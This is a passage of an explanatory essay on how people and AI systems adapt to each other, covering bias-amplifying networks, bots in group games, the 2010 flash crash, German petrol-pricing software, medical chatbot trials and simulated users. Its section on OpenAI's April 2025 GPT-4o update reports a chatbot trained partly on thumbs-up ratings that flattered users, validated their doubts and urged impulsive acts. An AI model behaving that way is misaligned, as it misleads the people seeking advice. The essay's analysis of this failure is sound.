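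The same chain made up only of people did not amplify the bias. Participants who learned from the first group's answers were about as biased as that group, and those who then saw these participants' answers did not become measurably more biased. People also gave way to another person much less often than to the network, in 11 per cent of disagreements. Part of the difference came from the label, since the network had less influence, though still some, when Glickman and Sharot told participants it was a person.

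A second task, judging the direction of moving dots, showed that algorithms can make people more accurate as well as more biased. Each participant worked in turn with three algorithms: one that was always right, one that overstated movement to the right, and one that made random errors. Working with the accurate algorithm reduced the average error in people's own estimates from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. The algorithm that overstated rightward movement shifted their estimates to the right. The two effects were equally large once scaled for comparison, but people reported that the accurate algorithm had influenced them more. If people don't notice a biased machine's influence, they are unlikely to correct for it.

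Glickman and Sharot also tested a commercial type of system, the image generator Stable Diffusion. When they prompted it for photographs of a financial manager, 85 per cent of the results showed white men. People who looked at these pictures became more likely to pick a white man from a row of six faces as the probable financial manager, while people who looked at abstract patterns did not.

Glickman and Sharot measured the two halves of the loop in the face task separately. People who leaned 3 points towards "sad" produced a network that leaned 15 points, and by the last block the network's users leaned 11. Each stage used new people, and the researchers did not retrain the network on the answers of those it had influenced, so the experiment doesn't show what a second round would do. If every round multiplied the error as the first did, the network and its users would soon call everything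 sad, much as the video service's predictions run away when a is 1.1. But a second round could well be weaker, since people who leaned heavily towards "sad" might start to doubt themselves or the machine.

### Rewarding a chatbot for pleasing people

In April 2025 OpenAI changed how it trained GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and the chatbot began to flatter its users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published within days of the change, reported that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

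OpenAI trains such a model partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, OpenAI scores them using several "reward signals", and the training makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. The signals measure whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The model's resulting behavior depends on which signals OpenAI uses and how it weights them. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

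Some made-up numbers show how this could produce flattery although nobody asked for it. Suppose an honest reply to a bad business plan scores 8 for quality and 5 for approval, and a flattering reply scores 6 and 9. If quality counts for 80 per cent of the total and approval for 20, the honest reply wins by 7.4 to 6.6. If the two count equally, the flattering reply wins by 7.5 to 6.5 with the same scores. OpenAI gives a similar explanation, saying it believes that the changes in the update together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers.

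The thumbs-up button probably wasn't the only thing that made ChatGPT flatter its users. The update combined several changes, including ones to memory and to how recent the model's information was. Each had looked beneficial when tested separately, but in what it called an early assessment, OpenAI said each may have contributed to the sycophancy once they were combined. OpenAI has also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it has no evidence that memory does so generally, and outsiders can't check any of these findings.

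Before the launch, OpenAI's standard evaluations, including those of behaviour, generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy at this stage, and it launched the update because users had responded well. OpenAI later called the launch the wrong decision.

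The user trial could hardly have caught the problem, because it measured much the same thing the model had been trained on, which was users' approval. If people tend to approve of flattery, a model trained on their approval will also do well in a test that measures it. The testers were more useful because they had their own idea of what a good answer looked like. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an outside account, says the testers had instructions to concentrate on tone and style, and none about sycophancy. OpenAI wrote only that some testers were more concerned about tone and style.

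OpenAI finished releasing the GPT-4o update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI also promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and to test for sycophancy before future launches.

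Hostile users had a large part in Tay's failure, but nobody attacked ChatGPT. People pressed a button to say whether they liked an answer, as OpenAI had invited them to. OpenAI also admitted that many people now asked ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, a use the company had seen less of even a year earlier and had not made a primary focus. Flattery that is mostly an irritation in an answer about code could do real harm in an answer about whether to leave one's husband.

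The episode did not visibly complete the loop, because OpenAI restored the old version before it could train another on people's reactions to the flattery. Whether a second round would have been worse depends on how flattery affects the people who receive it, which Cheng and colleagues studied in *Science* in 2026. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* reports that they found sycophantic answers to be common across the leading chatbots. According to the same summary, these answers can make people less willing to take responsibility or repair a conflict with somebody else, and they increase people's trust in the chatbot, their preference for it and their dependence on it.

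The last finding suggests that the loop can reinforce itself. If flattery makes people prefer a chatbot, they will probably rate it more highly, and a company that trains on those ratings will get a more flattering chatbot. People who have become less willing to make up after a quarrel may also give the chatbot a more one-sided account of it, and get agreement with that too. This second effect is a guess. Cheng and colleagues have evidence that flattery makes people prefer a chatbot, but they did not follow a chatbot and its users through repeated rounds of retraining. A simple model of retraining also leaves out that companies choose what to train on. OpenAI, for example, could see the ratings and still decide to give them less weight.

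### Models of the longer run

Nobody has yet watched a society and its language models adapt to each other for decades, so work on that scale relies on equations and simulation. Wu, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse*, propose a model with three quantities: people's cognitive ability (H), the quality of the data that people and machines produce (Q), and the capability of the machines (M). They change over time as follows:

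dH/dt = a(1 − u) − buH + r₁

dQ/dt = cH − dA + r₂

dM/dt = eQ − fS + r₃

The letters a to f are positive constants (this a is unrelated to the one in the video example), and the r terms stand for outside help such as education or the careful selection of data. The important quantity is u, the share of their thinking that people hand over to machines, which ranges from 0 to 1. People's ability grows when they think for themselves and decays when they don't. Able people improve the data, and good data improve the machines. A represents machine-made content, and S represents its contamination of the training data. Both increase with u and M.

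In Wu and colleagues' simulations, all three quantities grow together when people rely little on machines. They level off when reliance is moderate and there is enough outside help. When reliance is heavy, people's ability and data quality fall, and the machines settle at a level that Wu and colleagues interpret as low in diversity. They also describe a critical value of u beyond which the good equilibrium becomes unstable and the system moves to the bad one.

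The equations as printed contain no such tipping point. For any fixed u above zero, they have exactly one equilibrium, and the system returns to it after any disturbance. For example, if a and b are both 1 and there is no outside help, H settles at (1 − u)/u. That is 4 when people hand over a fifth of their thinking, 1 when they hand over half, and 0.25 when they hand over four fifths. More reliance is always worse, but there is no sudden drop. The "critical threshold" in the simulation is only the point where the data-quality curve bends most.

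A bigger problem for a theory of mutual adaptation is that M does not appear in the equation for H. However capable the machines become, people's ability depends only on u, and whoever runs the simulation sets u in advance. In reality, people presumably rely more on machines as the machines improve, and may rely less on them after a bad experience. This is how the machine changes its users, but the simulation assumes the result instead of modelling it. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the model is conceptual and not validated, but they offer testable predictions, such as that people who rely more on AI will write with a less varied vocabulary.

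Chakraborty (2026), in *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, uses a more elaborate set of equations, with physical, psychological and social layers. He proves that they have a single stable equilibrium under certain conditions, and simulates different amounts of governance. In the simulations, people and machines do well together under moderate governance. With too little or too much, one side can dominate, both can get stuck with small benefits, or development can be held back. But the equations include governance as a stabilising term, so some stabilising effect is to be expected.

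There is a little measured evidence on how long a machine's influence can last. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* describes an experiment in which people learned a task from earlier players, one generation after another. In some populations, the first generation learned from machine players. People in these populations moved more like the machines than people in all-human populations did, and a smaller difference remained three generations later. Rewards followed a similar pattern, so what people had retained was useful. One participant found the best strategy without a machine's help, and the players who came after that person also moved more like the machines.

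## What happens when many people and many machines interact

Tay was one machine among many people, but in a financial market or on an online encyclopedia, many machines and many people act at once, and each can respond to all the others. *Human-machine social systems* (Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues, 2024) reviews research on such mixed populations and gives three reasons why these populations may produce different results from people alone.

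The first-order difference is that machines act differently from people, which matters even if nobody knows they are there. The second-order difference is that people treat machines differently from other people, and machines also deal with each other. The third-order difference is that their presence can change how people treat one another. A single machine can make all three differences at once.

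### Bots that made random moves

In *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, Shirado and Christakis (2017) gave groups a colouring puzzle. Each player held one position in a network of 20 and chose green, orange or purple for it. The group succeeded when no two linked positions had the same colour, and everyone earned more the sooner this happened. Every network could be solved, but players had five minutes and saw only their own colour and those of their direct neighbours.

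Groups got stuck because a choice that is sensible locally can block the solution. Suppose Ann and Ben are linked and both are green, and each has an orange neighbour and a purple one. Any colour either of them picks will clash with somebody, so neither has a reason to change. The clash can last until somebody changes colour for no immediate benefit, or even at a temporary loss, and so gives a neighbour a reason to change.

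Of the 30 all-human groups, 20 solved the puzzle in time. In other groups, the researchers gave three of the 20 places to bots (programs that act on their own) without telling the human players. Every 1.5 seconds, each bot picked a colour that would reduce its clashes, if there was one. Some bots also picked at random 10 or 30 per cent of the time. When the bots picked at random 10 per cent of the time and held the best-connected positions, 17 of 20 groups succeeded, and the median time was 103 seconds, compared with 232 seconds for the all-human groups.

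None of the other eight combinations of randomness and position differed clearly from people playing alone. With nine comparisons, the chance that at least one would look this good by luck is roughly one in eight. A test across all the conditions also found a difference, which makes luck a less likely explanation, but the result would be more convincing if it did not come from one of nine comparisons.

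The amount of randomness in the bots' moves affected how people played with each other. Well-placed bots with no randomness reduced the number of clashes, but the remaining clashes lasted longer. With 30 per cent randomness, the whole network became unsettled. With 10 per cent, the bots helped resolve even clashes between people who had no link to any bot.

The more randomly the bots behaved, the less satisfied the human players were with their neighbours. If a company had trained these bots on ratings from their neighbours, as OpenAI trained GPT-4o partly on ratings from its users, it would probably have removed the randomness that helped the group. Making the bots more like people might not have helped either. Tsvetkova and colleagues describe another game in which bots trained on human behaviour adapted slowly, and mixed groups did worse than groups of only people or only bots.

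### Knowing that a partner is a machine

Players in the colour game all wanted the same result, but players in a prisoner's dilemma have partly conflicting interests. Each of the two earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment in which 698 people played this game for at least 50 rounds, about half with another person and half with a learning program called S++. The researchers correctly told roughly half of each group whether their partner was a person or a program and told the rest the opposite, to separate the effect of the partner's behaviour from the effect of its label.

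People cooperated with bots 46 per cent of the time and with other people 41 per cent of the time. Cooperation between people declined over the game, while cooperation with bots held steady because their algorithm, S++, rewarded cooperation, forgave some lapses and punished long runs of defection. But people cooperated about ten percentage points less when they believed that their partner was a bot, which eliminated the bots' advantage. When people knew what kind of partner they had, they cooperated less with bots than with other people for much of the game. Bots caught up only because cooperation between people had fallen so far.

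Labelling a partner as a bot made no clear difference to cooperation in the first round, but in the second and third rounds people cooperated less with partners labelled as bots, whatever the partner had done before. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, take the experiment as a sign that people can respond to a machine's behaviour without feeling obliged to return its cooperation. That fits the results, but people also cooperated less with supposed bots that had just defected, when there was no cooperation to return. A general distrust of bots would explain the lower cooperation in both cases.

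The label also affected the bot indirectly. S++ initially sets its expected payoff at the level of mutual cooperation. It lowers that figure when a partner defects, which makes it less likely to try for mutual cooperation. The figure fell further with people who knew they were playing a bot, so their distrust made S++ less likely to seek cooperation with them. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues told another 190 players that people do better if they treat the bot as a human, but the advice did not change the players' behavior.

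Disclosure doesn't always have this drawback. Shirado and Christakis repeated the colour game with 340 people who knew about the bots, and the bots helped just as much. In a later experiment, reported in *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (2020), they used a bot to rearrange the connections between people. Even a single bot could increase cooperation, and bots remained effective when people knew what they were. Disclosure probably did no harm in the colour game because players could gain nothing at a bot's expense. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player earns more by exploiting a cooperative partner, which is more tempting when people feel less guilt about exploiting a machine.

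Machines can also interfere with each other. Tsvetkova and colleagues mention driverless cars that learned from human driving and caused traffic jams when they met other driverless cars. On Wikipedia, bots have undone each other's edits over long periods, which Yasseri and colleagues call "persistent conflicts". According to the 2024 review, which Yasseri co-wrote, these conflicts are mostly routine maintenance or reflect disagreements between the bots' owners. If so, we can't tell from the edit record alone whether anything has gone wrong.

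### Drivers who stopped taking turns

A third-order difference is a difference in how people behave towards each other when machines are around. In *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023) had pairs of people drive small robot cars towards each other over the internet, on a road wide enough for only one. Leaving the road cut a car's speed by three quarters. Each pair played ten rounds, and each driver earned up to $1.50 a round for arriving quickly, or nothing if they took more than 30 seconds.

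Suppose two drivers repeatedly meet on a collision course. Each time, a driver who gets through without swerving gains b, and one who swerves gains b − c. If both drive straight, they crash and gain nothing. If they take turns giving way, each gains an average of b − c/2, which is more than the b − c each would gain if both always swerved. Taking turns is also fair, but one driver has to give way first without knowing whether the other will do the same next time.

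The researchers gave some pairs automatic braking, which stopped a car once when it came near an obstacle, some automatic steering, which swerved the car at the last moment, and some both. Half of the pairs in each condition could also send two fixed messages, "Go ahead" and "Thank you". The main experiment had 240 people, and the table gives the share of its rounds in which pairs were taking turns.

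| Assistance | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3% | 24.7% |
| Automatic braking | 7.3% | 32.0% |
| Automatic steering | 0% | 0% |
| Braking and steering | 5.3% | 5.3% |

Incentives explain much of this. With automatic steering, two drivers who both go straight no longer crash head-on, and each gets b − c*, where c* is the cost of the automatic swerve. If c* is no larger than c, going straight is at least as good as giving way, whatever the other driver does. People drove faster with automatic steering, and when they couldn't send messages, they left the swerving to the machine 88 per cent of the time. When they could send messages, they sent them 15 per cent of the time, compared with 42 per cent in cars without assistance. Some messages arrived after the cars had already passed each other.

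Incentives don't explain the bottom row so easily. With both systems, cars stopped and then swerved slowly, which left people worse off for driving straight on than for giving way. Pairs would have earned most by taking turns, as they would in cars without assistance, but messages did not help them do so. The assistance may have weakened people's sense that they had a problem to solve together, or they may not have worked out the new payoffs within ten rounds.

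Among pairs with messages, automatic steering raised earnings from 55.8 to 65.4 cents a round and reduced crashes. Drivers with automatic steering also earned more than the pairs without it who took turns. This is possible because b − c* is more than b − c/2 whenever the automatic swerve costs less than half as much as a manual one.

Shirado and colleagues describe the difference in earnings as a 14.7 per cent "surcharge" that unassisted drivers paid for the chance to take turns. But the researchers assigned people to the cars at random, so nobody chose to pay the surcharge, and it doesn't measure how much drivers valued taking turns. The survey after the game is better evidence that they valued it at all, because people were more satisfied with partners who had given way to them, regardless of how much they had earned.

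In a smaller experiment, 15 pairs had automatic steering for five rounds and then drove five rounds without it. After losing it, they did not give way measurably more often, slow down or send more messages. Pairs who got automatic steering halfway through changed their driving at once. This suggests that the effect of automatic steering can continue after it is removed, but a moderate recovery could easily go undetected with only 15 pairs and five rounds, and the experiment doesn't show how long the effect lasts.

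The loss of turn-taking during assisted driving is better established. Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues (2025), in *Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism*, studied 120 pairs, half with robot cars and half with virtual ones. Again, no pair with automatic steering ever took turns, with or without messages. In both studies, the two drivers had the same equipment and knew it. On real roads, only some cars have such systems, so a driver who relies on one may meet a driver who still expects people to take turns.

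### The crash of 6 May 2010

In some markets, high-frequency traders use programs that buy and sell large volumes too fast for a person to step in. Tsvetkova and colleagues find that these traders usually make markets work better. They lower the cost of trading, correct wrong prices and often dampen short-term swings. In experiments, people also traded more rationally when programs were in the market, and price bubbles shrank. However, the programs tend to react to the same public information in similar ways, so many of them may buy or sell at once.

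On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. The two federal market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, reconstructed the crash in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, a joint report published that September. They focused on the E-Mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies.

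At 2:32 p.m., with traders already nervous, a mutual fund group started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-frequency traders, who avoid holding large positions, were among the first buyers. At 2:41 they began selling aggressively, and over the next four minutes the price fell by about 3 per cent.

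With few other buyers left, the high-frequency traders passed contracts back and forth among themselves. In the fourteen seconds after 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of the total volume, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. At 2:45:28 a safeguard at the exchange stopped trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose. By then the fall had spread to individual shares, and as traders withdrew, some shares changed hands for as little as a cent or as much as $100,000.

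The selling program treated volume as a sign that the market could absorb more contracts. But volume also rises when the same contracts pass quickly from one trader to another. Suppose that ordinary trading comes to V₀ contracts a minute, and that each contract the fund sells leads to k contracts' worth of trading as others resell it. If Vₜ is the volume in minute t, then

Vₜ₊₁ = V₀ + 0.09k × Vₜ

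With k = 5, volume settles at about 1.8 times V₀. If k is above about 11, each minute's trading adds an even larger amount to the next minute's, and both volume and selling keep growing. The equation has the same form as the one for the video service that retrained on viewing it had caused. It is much simpler than the real market, but it shows how an order can speed up in response to trading it set off.

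A comparison in the regulators' report suggests that the selling rule mattered. The same fund group had earlier sold 75,000 contracts using a mixture of manual trading and programs that also took account of price and time. That sale took more than five hours, whereas the one on 6 May took about twenty minutes. The market was also calmer then, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference in outcome the rule caused.

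CME Group, which runs the exchange, disputed the order's importance, saying that it made up only 1.3 per cent of that day's trading in the contract. In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader working from his parents' house near London, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he meant to cancel, a practice known as "spoofing". He pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud the following year. Tsvetkova and colleagues conclude that high-frequency programs did not cause the crash but made it worse by amplifying price swings.

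These accounts are partly compatible because they address different questions. A large order could have started the fall in a market that other orders had weakened, and fast traders could have deepened it. The order's small share of the day's trading is weak evidence of its effect, which depended on how many willing buyers there were during those few minutes. Whether the crash would have happened without the order or without Sarao remains uncertain.

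### Petrol prices in Germany

Pricing software can cause a slower change that is harder to notice. A petrol station that cuts its price profits from the cut only while its rival charges more. Suppose two stations each sell 1,000 litres a day and earn 10 cents a litre, or €100. If one cuts its price by 2 cents and draws 400 litres from a rival that takes a day to respond, it earns €112 that day. If the rival matches the cut within minutes, it earns only about €80. A program that matches every cut quickly can therefore discourage cuts, even though nobody has agreed to keep prices high.

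*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, a 2020 working paper by Assad, Clark and colleagues, studied German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Margins rose by 9 per cent on average at stations that adopted it, but only where they had competitors. In places with two stations, margins did not change if only one adopted the software, but rose by 28 per cent if both did.

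A test of one station's software would probably have missed the increase. Better demand forecasts probably don't explain it, because they should also have helped stations without rivals. The increase began only about a year after both stations had adopted the software, which suggests that the programs slowly learned not to undercut each other. Managers could also have learned this and adjusted the settings. The stations did not announce when they adopted the software, so the researchers inferred it from sudden changes in pricing, such as more frequent changes and faster reactions to rivals, and will have misjudged some stations.

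Tsvetkova and colleagues also describe simulations in which programs arrived at high prices without communicating. The programs used Q-learning, a method that tries out actions and learns which bring the most reward over time. In experiments with small markets, such programs often kept prices higher than people did, and they encouraged high prices when they played with people. Fast reactions can also benefit people. In laboratory games run by Chasnov and colleagues, people did better against a machine that copied their cursor movements at once than against one that never moved. At the petrol stations, however, the two sides that adapt to each other are both sellers, and their customers pay the higher prices.

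### How far the findings carry

Tsvetkova and colleagues give several examples of machines improving a collective result. An analysis of 71 years of professional play in the board game Go suggests that human players made better decisions after the program AlphaGo appeared in 2016 and showed them new strategies. On Wikipedia, simple bots do a large share of the editing. When a bot that removes vandalism stopped working, the other bots and the human editors still removed the vandalism, though more slowly than usual. Wikipedia has several ways of finding bad edits, which made it less dependent on any one of them.

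One collective result can also improve while another gets worse. On Zooniverse, a website where volunteers help classify scientific data, people and programs together found likely supernovae better than either did alone, but the arrangement made volunteers less likely to stay. If enough of them left, the programs might also perform worse because fewer people would be working with them, though no one has observed this.

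Recent reviews find no general rule about whether adding machines helps. Yasseri and colleagues conclude that AI does not consistently strengthen or weaken cooperation, and that its effect depends on incentives, people's beliefs about the machine and the machine's place in the group. They also cite a 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which combinations of people and AI did better on average than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. Combinations tended to gain on creative tasks and lose on decisions. Most of that evidence comes from one person working with one system, so it may not apply to larger groups.

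Much of the theory about larger groups comes from simple models. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, report that a small share of agents that always cooperate can stabilise cooperation in a simulated population. They warn that such models usually treat the machines as independent, whereas one company may own many of them. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, say that research on the risks of interacting AI systems is only beginning. They explore the risks through imagined scenarios, including an electricity market in which trading programs follow one another or keep prices high without an agreement. The stock market and petrol station examples make both possibilities credible, but a scenario can't show how likely they are in an electricity market.

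Nearly all the experiments used simple bots or driving aids, and language models may behave differently in a group. Yasseri and colleagues cite evidence that people who use language models write more alike. If ten members of a committee consult the same model, they may have far fewer than ten independent opinions and may take their agreement as a sign that they are right.

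## Why testing the machine alone does not predict the system

Before releasing a chatbot, a company usually scores its answers to a fixed set of questions or to a small group of testers. The score measures how one version of the machine responds to those inputs. In the notation for retraining, it is Risk(θ, D₀), the average error of a machine with settings θ on the test data, D₀. After release, the error that matters is Risk(θ, D(θ)), where D(θ) is what people do once they have that machine.

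The errors a machine makes in testing can differ from those it makes in use because the public doesn't behave like the testers, as Microsoft learned within hours of launching its chatbot Tay. They can also diverge later, as people get used to the machine and use it differently, and as an adaptive machine changes along with them. Recruiting more varied testers reduces the mismatch at launch but does much less about later changes.

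### Medical advice from a chatbot

Even a machine that never changes can perform far worse with people than without them. The clearest evidence comes from a randomised trial at the University of Oxford, which appeared as a preprint in 2025 and in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026) describes how doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a young man with a severe headache after a night out, or a new mother who is constantly out of breath. The 1,298 participants in the UK had to say what the condition might be and what to do about it. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use, which was mostly a search engine.

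Nature Asia's *LLMs may not improve public medical decision-making* (2026) reports that the models, when given the scenarios directly, identified a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases and chose a correct action in 56.3 per cent. People using the same models identified a relevant condition in less than 34.5 per cent of cases and chose a correct action in less than 44.2 per cent. Their choice of action was no better than the control group's. According to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, people who used search tools named the condition more than 40 per cent of the time, so people with a chatbot did worse on this measure than either the chatbot alone or people without one.

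Information was lost in both directions between participants and the model. Participants often didn't know which details the model needed, and they tended to describe the case a bit at a time. Two of them described the same subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, and both mentioned a headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One wrote that they had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", and GPT-4o correctly advised getting help at once. The other wrote "terrible headache", and GPT-4o suggested a migraine and rest in a dark room. Doctors look for suddenness as a warning sign, so the difference was more than the subtle change of wording that Science News describes. A doctor who heard only "terrible headache" would probably have asked how it began.

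Chatbots frequently mentioned the relevant condition, but participants did not always notice or remember it, according to Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself*, an explainer by the researchers. The Doctor, the British Medical Association's magazine, adds that by the end of the chat participants often no longer considered it a real possibility. The chatbots also mixed good suggestions with bad ones, and participants had trouble telling them apart.

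To estimate the effect of these losses roughly, suppose that people could get the right condition only from the model. The model could supply it in 94.9 per cent of cases, but people named it in about 34.5 per cent, so they ended up giving only about 36 per cent of the available correct answers. A loss of 40 per cent in each direction would produce this result, since 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. With the same losses, a model with perfect medical knowledge would raise people's score by less than two percentage points. The real losses were probably larger, because some people must have recognised the condition without help.

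These figures may not carry over to patients. The participants were following a script, as The Decoder's *AI's medical skills are stuck behind a human bottleneck* points out, and someone with a real headache knows more about it and cares more about the answer. The researchers closely inspected only 30 conversations, so the evidence that information was lost is stronger than the evidence of where it was lost. They ran the study in late 2024 with state-of-the-art models, and newer ones may ask better questions. Bean and colleagues expected that a medical chatbot for the public would need to ask better questions, but an exam score wouldn't show whether it did.

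A language model can help some users a great deal, but a test of the model alone gives the same score whoever will use it. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial with 68 students, in which those with a model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5 per cent of the time, against 32.4 per cent for those without. Medical students know which symptoms to mention and can judge a suggested diagnosis, but medical training doesn't guarantee a benefit. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a trial in which access to GPT-4 did not measurably improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well by itself. Perhaps the physicians were more willing than the students to disregard the model, but the trials differed in too many ways to settle this.

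### Language models as stand-in users

A trial with 1,300 people is slow and expensive, so developers often have a second language model play the user. Bean and colleagues also tried this, but according to The Decoder, the simulated patients did better than real people and did not accurately reflect how people behaved. Salisbury (2026), in *AI medical chatbots*, compares the problem to drugs that work in a test tube but not in humans.

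Two studies of customer service measured the mismatch in more detail using τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles requests such as returning an order or changing a flight. Normally, a language model plays the customer, and software checks whether the records are correct at the end. Both studies replaced the simulated customer with real people and kept the agent the same.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, chose 18 shopping tasks at six levels of difficulty, from tasks the agent had never completed in five runs with a simulated customer to tasks it had always completed. Its average success rate over the six levels was 50 per cent with simulated customers, by design, and 45.2 per cent with American participants. The two averages were close because errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out. With people, the agent succeeded 30.8 per cent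 of the time on the tasks it had always failed with simulated customers, but only 39.0 per cent of the time on the tasks it had completed in 60 per cent of simulated runs.

Chance may account for some of the difference on the hardest tasks. A task with a one-in-five success rate has about a one-in-three chance of failing in all five runs. Chance doesn't explain the shortfall on the moderate tasks, although there were only three tasks at each level.

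The choice of simulated customer also affected the score. On the full set of 115 shopping tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0 per cent of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9 per cent when Sonnet 4.5 did. A company could therefore report an improvement of nearly nine points after changing only the model that simulates the customer.

The agent succeeded in 50.6 per cent of tasks for white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4 per cent for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulation was also less accurate for the vernacular speakers, with simulated and real success rates differing by an average of 20.3 points, compared with 11.7 for speakers of the standard dialect. A company that tested only with simulated customers would have missed both differences.

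Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people work through all 165 of the benchmark's shopping and airline tasks, and compared them with 31 simulators. The simulated customers were too cooperative and gave most of their details at the start. When the agent made a mistake, they quietly changed course, whereas people would object. The best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100 on an index combining six measures of similarity to people, while different groups of people, compared with one another, scored 92.7. More capable models were not reliably better at imitating people, and four models trained specifically to do so scored between 46.9 and 67.2.

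Simulated customers predicted the agent's success rates better than the index suggests. GPT-4o scored only 31.5 out of 100 for writing like a human customer, but the agent's success rates with it differed from those with people by an average of 9.6 points, compared with 8.1 points between groups of people. A poor imitation of a customer may therefore still give a usable estimate of how often an agent completes routine tasks. It is a worse guide to whether people will like the agent. GPT-5.1 overestimated how human-like people would find the agent by 55 per cent of the rating scale.

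Researchers can also make simulated users more difficult. *VeriSim* (2026) adds "noise" to the way simulated patients communicate, which lowered one medical model's score from 78.4 to 62.8. Human evaluators rated the conversations 4.05 out of 5 for realism. This is evidence that the conversations looked plausible, but only a comparison with actual patients could show whether the lower score is accurate.

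### What can be predicted at all

In *Hybrid Information Systems*, Boyd claims that, except in simple cases, we can learn the outcome of self-organisation only by waiting or by running a simulation. How well this claim holds depends on whether we are trying to predict a single course of events, the range of outcomes, or the stable state in which the system ends up.

The video service that retrains every night shows the difference. Suppose that each predicted minute causes half a minute of extra viewing, and that chance also moves each night's viewing up or down, with a standard deviation of 2 minutes:

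θₜ₊₁ = 10 + 0.5θₜ + chance

Nobody can predict the exact nightly figures, because they depend on chance events that have not happened yet. But we can calculate the overall pattern without waiting for those events or simulating them. Viewing will still settle around 20 minutes, as it did without chance, and its standard deviation will then be 2/√(1 − 0.5²), or about 2.3 minutes. If the chance variation follows a bell curve, viewing will fall between about 15.5 and 24.5 minutes on 95 per cent of nights.

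To predict a single course of events with a chatbot, we would have to know who will write what, and when. This is hopeless for more than a few exchanges, because a small difference in a message can change the reply, and then the next message. Knowing a lot about both sides may not help much. *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?* (2026) cites research on speed dating in which the largest share of the variation in desire was specific to the pair, and what people had reported about themselves beforehand could not predict that share.

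People can often predict a range of outcomes. Anyone who knew Twitter could have listed racist abuse among the likely results of releasing Tay there, even though nobody could have predicted the exact wording of its worst post. Tsvetkova and colleagues describe possible outcomes for whole classes of systems. For example, whether trading programs mainly steady a market or set off crashes depends on how common and fast the programs are, how good their information is, and how experienced the human traders are. A regulator can use these factors to prepare for a crash without knowing when it will happen. Estimating the probability of a crash is harder because it requires a record of comparable cases.

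Researchers can predict a stable end state if they know how each side responds to the other and those responses lead to a single equilibrium, as in the laboratory games with a cursor. If there are several equilibria, researchers may be able to identify all of them but not which one the system will reach. If people or machines keep finding new ways to act, the system may never settle.

Boyd is therefore roughly right about single courses of events but too pessimistic about ranges and end states, though he could answer that the video service is one of his simple exceptions. He also treats simulation too much like waiting. A simulation harms nobody and can run thousands of times to give a range of outcomes, while waiting gives only one history. But a simulation needs a rule for how people behave, which waiting does not. A calculation needs such a rule too, and it takes evidence from actual viewers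 to establish that each predicted minute adds half a minute of viewing.

### Simulated populations

Language models might supply the missing rule. A researcher describes a person to the model, asks it to respond as that person would, and repeats this for a population. These simulated people are often called "digital twins".

In one favourable case, *LLM Powered Social Digital Twins* (2026) used simulated people to predict how much people moved around during the Covid-19 pandemic. After being calibrated with observed behaviour, the simulation made predictions 20.7 per cent better than a standard machine-learning method did. The result is promising, but the test covered only ten simulated people on ten dates, which is too few to validate the approach.

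Simulated people also tend to be too much alike. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) reviews 21 studies and finds that most checked whether the average response matched that of real people. Fewer checked the variation, and those that did usually found less of it than among real people. In *Assessing the Human-Likeness of LLM-Driven Digital Twins* (2025), a survey of trust in health care, the digital twins' answers clustered around the middle of the scale. On two questions, they expressed about 1.4 standard deviations less distrust than people did.

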